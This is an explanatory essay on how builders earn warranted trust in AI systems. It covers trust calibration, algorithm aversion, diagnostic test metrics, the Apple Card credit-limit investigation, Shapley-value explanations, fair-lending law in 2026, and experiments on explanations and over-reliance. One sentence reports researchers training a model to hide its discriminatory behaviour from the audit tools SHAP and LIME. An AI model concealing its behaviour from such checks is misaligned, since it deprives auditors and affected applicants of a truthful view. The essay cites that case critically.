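# How builders earn trust in AI systems: explanation, testing, stated limits, gradual rollout, audits and monitoring

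## What it means to trust an AI system, and six ways to earn it

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions people used to make unaided, such as whether to lend to an applicant, whether an X-ray shows a tumour, or when a car should brake. Research on trust in these systems grew out of work on autopilots and industrial controllers, whose operators had to judge when to leave the machine in charge and when to take over. It has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large sets of examples. These rules are often so complex that the program's own engineers cannot explain a given answer. Builders and customers cannot decide whether to depend on such a system just by reading its code, so they need other evidence.

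In late 2019 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed six ways to earn trust in AI systems in *Building Trustworthy AI*, a letter to his newsletter's readers. He first granted that some AI systems don't work, so customers are sometimes right to be wary, and then asked, "How can we persuade people to trust an algorithm?"

His list opens with explainability. If a system can give reasons for its decisions, people can check those reasons. Ng's example was the Apple and Goldman Sachs credit card, whose credit limits New York's financial regulator was then investigating for gender bias. Testing can also build some trust without any explanation. Many people take medicines whose biochemistry no one fully understands, because the drugs have passed randomized trials and won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ng thought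 a black-box algorithm might earn trust in the same way. He also listed boundary conditions, meaning a clear statement of where the system should work. The makers of an X-ray reader, for example, might specify how bright an image must be and at what resolution, and then test the reader against those limits.

In a gradual rollout, the X-ray reader starts by assisting radiologists and takes over more of the work only as data accumulate and the software improves. In an audit, a third party checks that the system has little or no gender or racial bias and meets certain performance standards. Monitors and alarms alert the builders when something goes wrong after launch, so that serious problems reach someone who can fix them. Ng did not present any of these as a cure-all. In the same issue of the newsletter, *Google AI Explains Itself, Neural Net Fights Bias, AI Demoralizes Champions*, a news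 item on Google's explanation tools included the comment that explainability has limits, since people can't always explain their own decisions either.

Ng ends the letter by writing that he finds it "at least as important to convince myself that a solution works" before he asks a customer to rely on it. By that standard, the techniques on his list should convince the builder as well as the customer, and one that impresses customers may not satisfy a sceptical engineer.

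### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would do harm. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) points out that someone who already knows the answer runs no risk by consulting a machine. An experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore doesn't measure trust.

Reliance is whether people follow, check or override the output. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk and colleagues (2023) give the medical example of a physician who delegates a prediction to an AI system and accepts the result. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work on AI still draws on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Usage figures alone are weak evidence of trust because, as Lee and See point out, an operator may trust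 an automatic controller but leave it switched off if she has no time to engage it or if engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

An AI system's trustworthiness is how well it actually does what people depend on it to do. Jacovi and Miller insist on specifying what that is, and call it a contract. A diagnostic model may be trustworthy for patients like those in its training data but not for others, and a model with good overall accuracy may still break a contract not to discriminate by race. They argue that trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. In their example, companies with large budgets tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. One possible test is to measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and then measure their trust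 again. The amount by which trust changes is the amount that was warranted. People can also place unwarranted trust in a good system, which hurts nobody but means they have not judged the system well.

A system's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it in two ways. The first is through its reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, and a user may trust a model once she understands how it really reaches its answers and finds that this matches her idea of sound reasoning. Both conditions matter, so a layman who does not know what sound reasoning looks like in an expert field gains little from a simple, readable model. The second is through its behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and Miller call this kind of trust, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. The test cases have to resemble the cases the user will bring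 later, and the score has to measure what she cares about. Of Ng's techniques, only explainability builds trust through reasoning. Testing, audits, gradual rollout and monitoring all produce records of behaviour, and boundary conditions define the cases to which a record applies.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Lee and See open with cases of too much trust and too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had given these failures their usual names, misuse and disuse, in a 1997 paper, which used "abuse" for the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for its effect on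 human performance.

Trust should follow differences in a system's capability as well as match it on average. Lee and See describe two ways it can fall short. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the machine's capability changes a great deal, and it lacks specificity if she trusts the whole installation equally when only some of its functions work well. If an image reader copes with sharp photographs but fails on dim ones, a user's trust in it should vary from picture to picture, so there is good reason to state boundary conditions to users as well as engineers.

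Some researchers have tried to compute the mismatch between trust and trustworthiness while a person is using the system. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot prototype that estimates the user's trust, H, and the system's trustworthiness, M, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates Δ = H − M. The prototype classes the user as over-trusting if Δ exceeds a chosen threshold, and as under-trusting if Δ falls below minus that threshold. A builder who wants to close the gap has to know M first, but the prototype's M started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task at hand, which the researchers list among the design's shortcomings.

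For a single piece of advice the possibilities reduce to four.

| | User follows the output | User overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

The table can be used only if someone can eventually establish whether the system was right. Benk, who led the review of trust research, has since criticized that assumption with Sokol in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks an AI tool for the way. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and injures her head. Because she followed correct advice, this counts as appropriate reliance in the table, though perhaps she should have asked whether to turn back. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal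 where the options and outcomes are known, but object to applying it to decisions where they aren't. This seems right, and it limits the table's use. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient has cancer, but there may be no way to establish whether a new product is safe enough to release.

### Persuasion or trustworthiness

Persuading people, which Ng asked how to do, may be the wrong aim. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a similar argument about companies and public institutions. In *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, which draws on her experience of banking, she calls it foolish to aim simply for "more trust". In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, she rejects the standard claim that trust has greatly declined, as well as the goals of increasing and rebuilding it. According to the transcript of the talk on VoiceTube,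 the proper aim is more trustworthiness and better judgement about who is trustworthy. She also warns that demands for proof can backfire, as when midwives have to tick boxes instead of attending to difficult work.

O'Neill's argument also applies to software. A technique can increase trust in a system without making the system more reliable. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

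Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them, and its user follows 60% of the advice without being able to tell good advice from bad. She reaches the right decision 56 times, 48 by following good advice and 8 by rejecting bad. If a slick demonstration persuades her to follow 90% of the advice, just as indiscriminately, she gets 74 decisions right, although she follows 18 pieces of bad advice instead of 12. But if the system is right in only 40 cases, the same demonstration reduces her right decisions from 48 to 42. In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right and *f* the share she follows, she decides correctly in a share *fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) of cases, which grows with *f* only when *p* is above one half. Persuading users to follow more advice indiscriminately therefore helps them if the system is good and harms them if it is bad. The user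 can't tell which kind she has, so the builder needs to know. Ng's habit of convincing himself first thus seems to be the condition that makes persuading others acceptable.

One reply to O'Neill's objection, which also follows from the same arithmetic, is that making a system trustworthy does nothing for people who won't use it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, note that in medicine, rejecting a safe and reliable system can itself do harm. The reply depends on whether people actually reject systems they have reason to use.

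*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that they do. It reports five studies with about 2,400 participants, some in a university laboratory and some online. In the basic design, participants forecast how well real business-school students had done, using details from their applications. One group first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second group made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to the model's next forecasts or to a human's (their own, in most of the studies).

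Human forecasters made 15 to 29% more error than the model on the students, and 90 to 97% more on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that made the comparison, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of them.

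"Algorithm aversion" is a broad name for a fairly specific effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) notes that most participants with no information about the model's performance chose the model. Seeing it err put people off, and on the business-school task it missed by more than 20 percentiles on average. The stakes were a few dollars, and a hospital or a bank may behave differently. Still, the finding is awkward for Ng's list, because honest testing and gradual rollout both expose a system's mistakes and so can reduce the trust they are meant to build.

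In their follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a model's forecasts when they could adjust them. The researchers asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' results on a mathematics test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles used less than half of that allowance on average, and the groups with some freedom to adjust made more accurate forecasts and earned more than the group without it. In later experiments in the series, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected people's willingness to use the model.

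Letting people adjust a model's forecasts is an easy and effective way to get a good model used, but it is persuasion in the sense that worries O'Neill, because the model was no more accurate for the people who could adjust it. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use forecasts from a previous participant with no expertise if they could modify them. People's preference for control therefore does not reflect the quality of the advice. Whether the extra reliance does any good depends on how good the builder's model is.

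Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, says that users should not trust an AI product completely. It says that admitting a prediction could be wrong may make users trust that prediction less, but suggests that they may rely on the product more in the long run because it disappoints them less often. The guide presents this long-term benefit as a possibility, not a measured result.

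### Reading a test result

Builders who want to convince themselves that a system works and users who have just watched one fail both need to know how many mistakes of each kind to expect. Medicine has standard measures for this. For example, suppose an AI system tries to detect an illness that 30 out of 1,000 patients have.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. With a sensitivity of 60%, it flags 18 of the 30 ill patients and misses 12. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. With a specificity of 88%, it does not flag about 854 of the other 970 patients and raises a false alarm for about 116. The staff therefore see about 134 alarms, 18 of them real. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 18 out of 134, or about 13%.

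That figure surprises people who have just heard "88%". The reason is the rarity of the illness, as the general formula makes plain, where prevalence means the share of patients who are ill:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a prevalence of 3%, this comes to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.1164), or 13%. In a ward where 300 in 1,000 patients are ill, the same system produces 180 true alarms and 84 false ones, for a PPV of 68%. Plain accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is even less helpful. It is 87% in the first example, where a system that never raised an alarm would score 97%.

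Most detection systems first compute a risk score and flag everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the example system gave only two scores, flag and no flag, the probability that it flagged an ill patient but not a healthy one would be 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.528. The two would tie with probability 0.424, and ties count half, so the AUROC would be 0.74. This calculation does not use prevalence, so the AUROC alone cannot show how often alarms are right, which a nurse needs to know when deciding whether to get up. An AUROC of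 0.74 is compatible with alarms that are right 13% of the time and with alarms that are right 68% of the time.

Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who balanced false alarms against missed cases without considering how rare the condition is. A nurse who has learned to ignore this system is right about most alarms, but she will also ignore 18 ill patients. If checking on a patient takes a minute and the illness kills, she should probably answer all 134 alarms, and she is more likely to keep doing so if someone has told her beforehand that about seven in eight will be false. A builder who advertised only the specificity, even accurately, would have misled her about what an alarm means. For a hospital alarm, as for a credit card or a driverless taxi, whether a technique changed what people believed about the system is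 a separate question from whether it gave them good reason to believe it.

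## The Apple Card: explaining a credit decision

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Advertisements said it was created by Apple, "not a bank", but Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, decided who got a card and on what terms, and ran customer service, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). iPhone owners could apply in an app and start spending within minutes. Millions of Americans applied in the first few months.

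On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur began tweeting about the card. The bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage. He blamed sex discrimination. He also complained that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference, and that new cardholders had to wait six months for a higher limit. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife, even though they shared bank accounts and assets. Within days the bank had reviewed both couples' files again, raised the women's limits to match their husbands', and dropped the six-month wait.

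Raising the limits settled two complaints but did not explain why the limits had differed. The Department, which supervises Goldman Sachs's New York bank, opened the inquiry that Ng mentioned in his letter. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, analysed the bank's lending data, and published its findings in March 2021.

### What the regulator found

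The Department looked for two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, a lender intentionally uses sex or another prohibited characteristic in its decisions. In disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. The Department found no rule that gave women lower limits and no evidence that the bank judged them by different standards.

The Department's examiners tested for disparate impact by running a regression on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. Such a regression estimates how much outcomes differ between men and women who are otherwise alike in the data. The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the data did not show a violation of fair lending law. The published report doesn't list the characteristics that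 the examiners held constant or give the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders can't check the analysis. The sample was very large, though, and the same unit had found improper practices at other lenders in the previous year.

The bank also had to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department of discrimination. It did so every time, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts, missed payments and credit utilization (the share of available credit a person is using). All the factors were lawful, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's policy. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit records. For example, only one spouse might be on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Many wrongly believed that sharing finances entitled them to equal terms.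 Apple Card also didn't let customers add a spouse as an authorized user, so each spouse had to apply alone.

The bank could explain its credit decisions, although the entrepreneur had suspected that they came from a "black box" nobody understood. But the bank had not explained them to the applicants, and the Department thought more openness could have prevented some of the confusion.

### From a score to a list of reasons

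A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up, and compares the total with a pass mark. To explain a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group and reports the largest shortfalls. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the main rules on credit discrimination, describes two acceptable reference groups in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. One is applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is all applicants. Lenders may also use any method that gives substantially similar results.

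Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an applicant scores 48.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 22 | 26 | 4 | 36 | 14 |
| Credit utilization | 12 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 62 | 14 | 76 | 28 |

The applicant lost the most points on credit utilization when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment history when compared with everyone. Both explanations of the refusal are accurate, and the lender may send her either, though the first is more useful if she wants to know what kept her from passing.

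The commentary requires the lender to give reasons based on factors it actually scored, and to include every principal reason. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so a lawful explanation may still leave the applicant unsure why she was turned down.

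Subtracting points works because each factor contributes to the total independently of the others. In many machine-learning models the factors interact, so a missed payment may lower the score more for someone who has also used up most of her credit. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the bank Wells Fargo, shows how to divide the lost points among the factors in such cases. Suppose a reference applicant with no missed payments and low utilization scores 70. Missed payments alone would reduce the score to 60, high utilization alone to 55, and the two together to 30. The declined applicant has both, so she scores 40 points below the reference. Separately, the two factors account for 10 and 15 of those points, and the remaining 15 come from their combination.

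The solution is to turn the reference applicant into the declined one by changing one factor at a time, in every possible order, and to average each factor's effect. If payments change first, the score drops 10 points, then another 30 when utilization changes. If utilization changes first, the score drops 15 points, then another 25 when payments change. The average drop is 17.5 points for payments and 22.5 for utilization, which add up to the full 40, so the lender would report utilization first.

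These averages are Shapley values, after a 1953 method for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with *K* factors, let *v*(*S*) be the points lost when the factors in a set *S* take the declined applicant's values and all the others keep the reference applicant's. The contribution of factor *k* is then

E(*k*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *K*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

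where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *k*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*. If the model is a plain sum of points, the second bracket is the same in every order and the formula gives back the scorecard's shortfalls.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a black box, but the number of outputs it needs grows quickly with the number of factors. Two factors require four outputs, three require eight, and 20 require more than a million. Nair and colleagues point out that fewer are needed if factors interact only in pairs. Each of the 190 pairs among 20 factors then requires four outputs, for a total of 760.

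An explanation based on Shapley values still depends on which applicants are used for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and utilization (balance divided by credit limit) of 53%. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to her bad score. When they instead used passing applicants with delinquency records closer to hers, whose utilization averaged 27%, her utilization contributed most, although she and the model were unchanged. Swapping factors one at a time can also create impossible applicants, whose utilization doesn't match their balance and limit, so the researchers swap all three together.

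They also separate a factor's effect on the score from the information it adds about default. Suppose people with the same record in every other respect default 10% of the time, and the estimate rises to 20% once the lender learns this applicant's utilization, the share of their card limits they have used. That information multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. A model may attribute much of a low score to utilization even though the applicant's payment history already indicated most of the same risk. The list of reasons accurately describes how the model produced the score, but doesn't show whether the model was right to score the applicant that way.

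### One decision and the whole system

Ng expected that an explainable algorithm would show whether gender bias lay behind the Apple Card's credit limits. It would if the model used sex as an input. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives the example of a refused home loan for which SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, shows gender as the largest contributor. But US law forbids lenders from considering sex, and the Department found that Goldman Sachs had a programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of its model. An explanation of a model that doesn't use sex as an input can't list sex as a reason, even if women get much worse results.

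Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a lender that gives a high limit only to people with at least ten years of credit in their own name. If 600 of the men and 400 of the women qualify, the lender can truthfully and lawfully tell the other 1,000 applicants that their credit history is too short. An investigator could read all 1,000 explanations and find no mention of sex. She would see the difference by comparing the share of each group that got the high limit, 60% of men and 40% of women.

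A regression that held length of credit history constant would not show that gap either. Everyone with a long history gets the high limit and everyone else gets the low one, so sex makes no difference among people with equal histories. The rule's fairness depends on how well it predicts repayment and whether another rule would predict it as well while excluding fewer women. Perhaps 250 of the women with short histories, and 100 of the men, have spent years helping to pay a mortgage in a spouse's name and repay their debts as reliably as people with long histories. If the lender could verify those payments and count them, 70% of men and 65% of women would get the high limit. The explanations could not have revealed this, because each correctly described how the old rule worked.

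The Department's finding about men and women with equivalent credit characteristics resembles the controlled comparison in this example. It is good evidence against the entrepreneur's charge that the bank treated his wife differently because she was a woman, but weaker evidence about whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. The Department made a similar point when it warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality, because income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination and lenders develop their models on past lending data.

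Explanations of complex models can also mislead when used as evidence of fairness. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) notes that regulators justify notices of refusal partly as a way to prevent discrimination, but cites research that found explanation tools to be unreliable indicators of discrimination. In one case, researchers trained a model to hide its discriminatory behaviour from SHAP and a similar tool, LIME. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats this danger as inherent in all explanations produced after the fact, and argues that such methods cannot reliably certify a model as fair with only black-box access to it.

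A defender of Ng's claim could reply that an investigator can collect thousands of explanations and check whether some factor hurts women more often than men. That would work much better than relying on one explanation, but she would need to know each applicant's sex, and she would be running a statistical test on the whole system with the explanations as data. *Explaining Models* (2019) reports an experiment on people's fairness judgements that looked separately at unfairness across a whole model and at discrepancies between particular cases.

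Explanations are better than a regression at exposing mistakes about individuals. The Department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission report that found errors in 5% of consumers' credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. If a lender tells a woman it rejected her application because of missed payments, and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute. A regression on 400,000 applicants would not have revealed that error. Ng was therefore right that explanations can identify problems, but answering the bias question in the Apple Card case required the regression, which could not show why the entrepreneur's wife had such a low limit.

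### The law in 2026

Federal law has since moved away from statistical tests of lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in credit, and the CFPB implements it through Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B recognized an "effects test" for disparate impact, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, and that November the CFPB proposed to drop the test. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) links the CFPB's change of course to the order. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

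Under the new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, the effects test does not apply to ECOA. A lender can still break the rule by designing or applying a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. So the ten-year requirement in the example above would violate the federal regulation only if the lender meant it to work against women.

Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) sets out the dispute. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text never mentions disparate impact and lacks the language about effects found in other statutes, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. The plaintiffs, who include the National Fair Housing Alliance and SolasAI, a company whose software helps lenders find bias in their models, reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics,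 and that the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law as covering effects. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that they sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The article predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the CFPB may well win there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

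The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the rule leaves the federal Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged. A state regulator may therefore still have grounds to run the kind of test New York ran, but a lender can no longer assume that federal examiners will want to see one.

None of the rule's three main changes concerns the duty to give reasons. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and if it takes "adverse action" it must state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, and worsening an individual customer's terms. The CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may pick reasons from its sample checklist when none really fits. The official commentary strongly suggests that they may not, because it requires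 reasons that accurately describe the factors scored.

This duty usually doesn't apply to a low limit. Under the CFPB definition, a lender that offers less credit than the applicant requested has not taken adverse action if the applicant uses or expressly accepts it. Someone who starts spending on a card with a disappointing limit is therefore not entitled to reasons. A separate federal law requires a notice when a lender relies on a credit report to give someone materially worse terms than many other customers receive. The notice must include the credit score and the main factors that lowered it. However, the Federal Reserve's *Adverse Action Disclosures* explains that for credit cards this comparison is based on the interest rate on purchases, so a low limit alone does not trigger that notice either.

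A cardholder who is refused a higher limit can get the lender's reasons, because the CFPB treats the refusal as adverse action if she followed the lender's procedures for applying. Goldman Sachs's procedures made new customers wait six months before applying, which seems to have prevented them from getting reasons this way when those surprised by their limits were most likely to want them.

### Remedies

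Dropping the six-month wait was therefore probably the most useful remedy for people with low limits. Apple also began listing on its website the kinds of data used to set credit terms, such as payment histories, disposable income and credit reports, with advice on improving the chance of approval. Customers could then see which factors the bank considered, but not which had determined their own limits.

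In June 2020 the companies introduced Path to Apple Card, which gives some declined applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying on time or reducing card debt. The bank approves those who complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The instructions are more useful to an applicant than the phrase "credit utilization" in a letter, because the applicant learns what to change and the bank commits to a result. But the programme serves people the bank refused, who already had a right to reasons, and the entrepreneur's wife would not have qualified because she had a card.

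The Department thought a better-managed rollout might have prevented the problems. The bank had internal deadlines and was under pressure to launch by a particular date, and it seemed unprepared for its model to produce limits that surprised people. Ng gave a similar warning in *Making AI Fair, Accountable, and Reliable*, a later letter about a talk to government auditors: banks risk unintended consequences if they rush credit-scoring systems into use without the expertise to evaluate them.

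In the months after the launch, Goldman Sachs ran a smaller, more cautious experiment. It offered a second assessment to some applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. This assessment used their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. The bank capped their credit limits at $2,500 and ended the programme after finding that the extra data did not make its decisions more accurate.

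## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge an AI

A loan applicant can check a lender's reasons for refusing her because she knows whether she has missed a payment. People who take advice from an AI system often know less about the case, which is why they need advice. An explanation is useful if it helps them tell good advice from bad. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this many times, mostly on members of the public doing everyday tasks. In the early studies, explanations generally did not prevent over-reliance.

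In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to do a task alone, with an AI system's answer, or with both the answer and an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and include items that the AI gets wrong, so they can count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

They need both counts because an explanation may make people agree with the AI more often, even when it is wrong. Like the slick demonstration described earlier, such an explanation would help users of a good system and harm users of a bad one. The table shows the results for 100 yes-or-no questions if explanations raise agreement from 70% to 80% for both right and wrong answers.

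| Questions the AI gets right | Correct decisions at 70% agreement | Correct decisions at 80% agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 + 6 = 62 | 64 + 4 = 68 | +6 |
| 50 | 35 + 15 = 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 28 + 18 = 46 | 32 + 12 = 44 | −2 |

When the AI gets 80 questions right, the explanations add six correct decisions, but participants have not become better at judging the advice. They would make even more correct decisions by following it every time. If the explanations instead raised agreement with right advice to 80% but lowered agreement with wrong advice to 60%, participants would make 72 correct decisions, and the increase would come from better judgement.

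On questions with more than two possible answers, people who reject wrong advice may still choose a wrong answer. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the rise in agreement with right advice, *b* the rise in agreement with wrong advice, and *s* the chance that someone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer herself. The change in accuracy is then

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*bs*

If *a* and *b* are equal, accuracy rises whenever *p* exceeds *s* ÷ (1 + *s*). The threshold is one half for yes-or-no questions, where *s* is 1, but only one third when *s* is one half. So on a hard multiple-choice test, an explanation that merely persuades people can raise their scores even if the AI is wrong more often than it is right.

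### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four of the earlier experiments, with 3,800 online participants in all. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple pricing model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of an apartment or eight, but the predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

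In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for how odd that combination is, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to that price than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones.

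One would expect the opposite, since the formula contains the number that causes the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were so busy with the figures on the screen that they overlooked the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the formula made it harder for people without the message to correct the model, but it made no significant difference for those who saw the message.

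The third experiment, with 1,000 people, gave a further clue. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| ÷ |model's price − first price|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has moved three quarters of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. People gave the simple, visible formula about as much weight as the eight-feature black box. This time those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the errors, perhaps because they had already judged each apartment themselves.

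These results cover only lay people and one type of model, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately. Still, a formula with two numbers is about as simple as a pricing model can be, and most systems that need explaining are much more complicated.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Other researchers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and found that in every case the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In another, on predicting low blood oxygen, the AUROC was 0.66 for people, 0.78 for people with the AI, and 0.81 for the AI alone. When the AI is that much better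 than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which people and the AI were about equally good. They gave each of 1,626 crowd workers one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

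They also tested explanations more strictly than earlier studies had. Every participant with AI help saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, and only some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. People and the AI together did better than either one alone, but the explanations didn't improve accuracy further. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Explanations of the AI's answer usually helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did somewhat better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors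 without help, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

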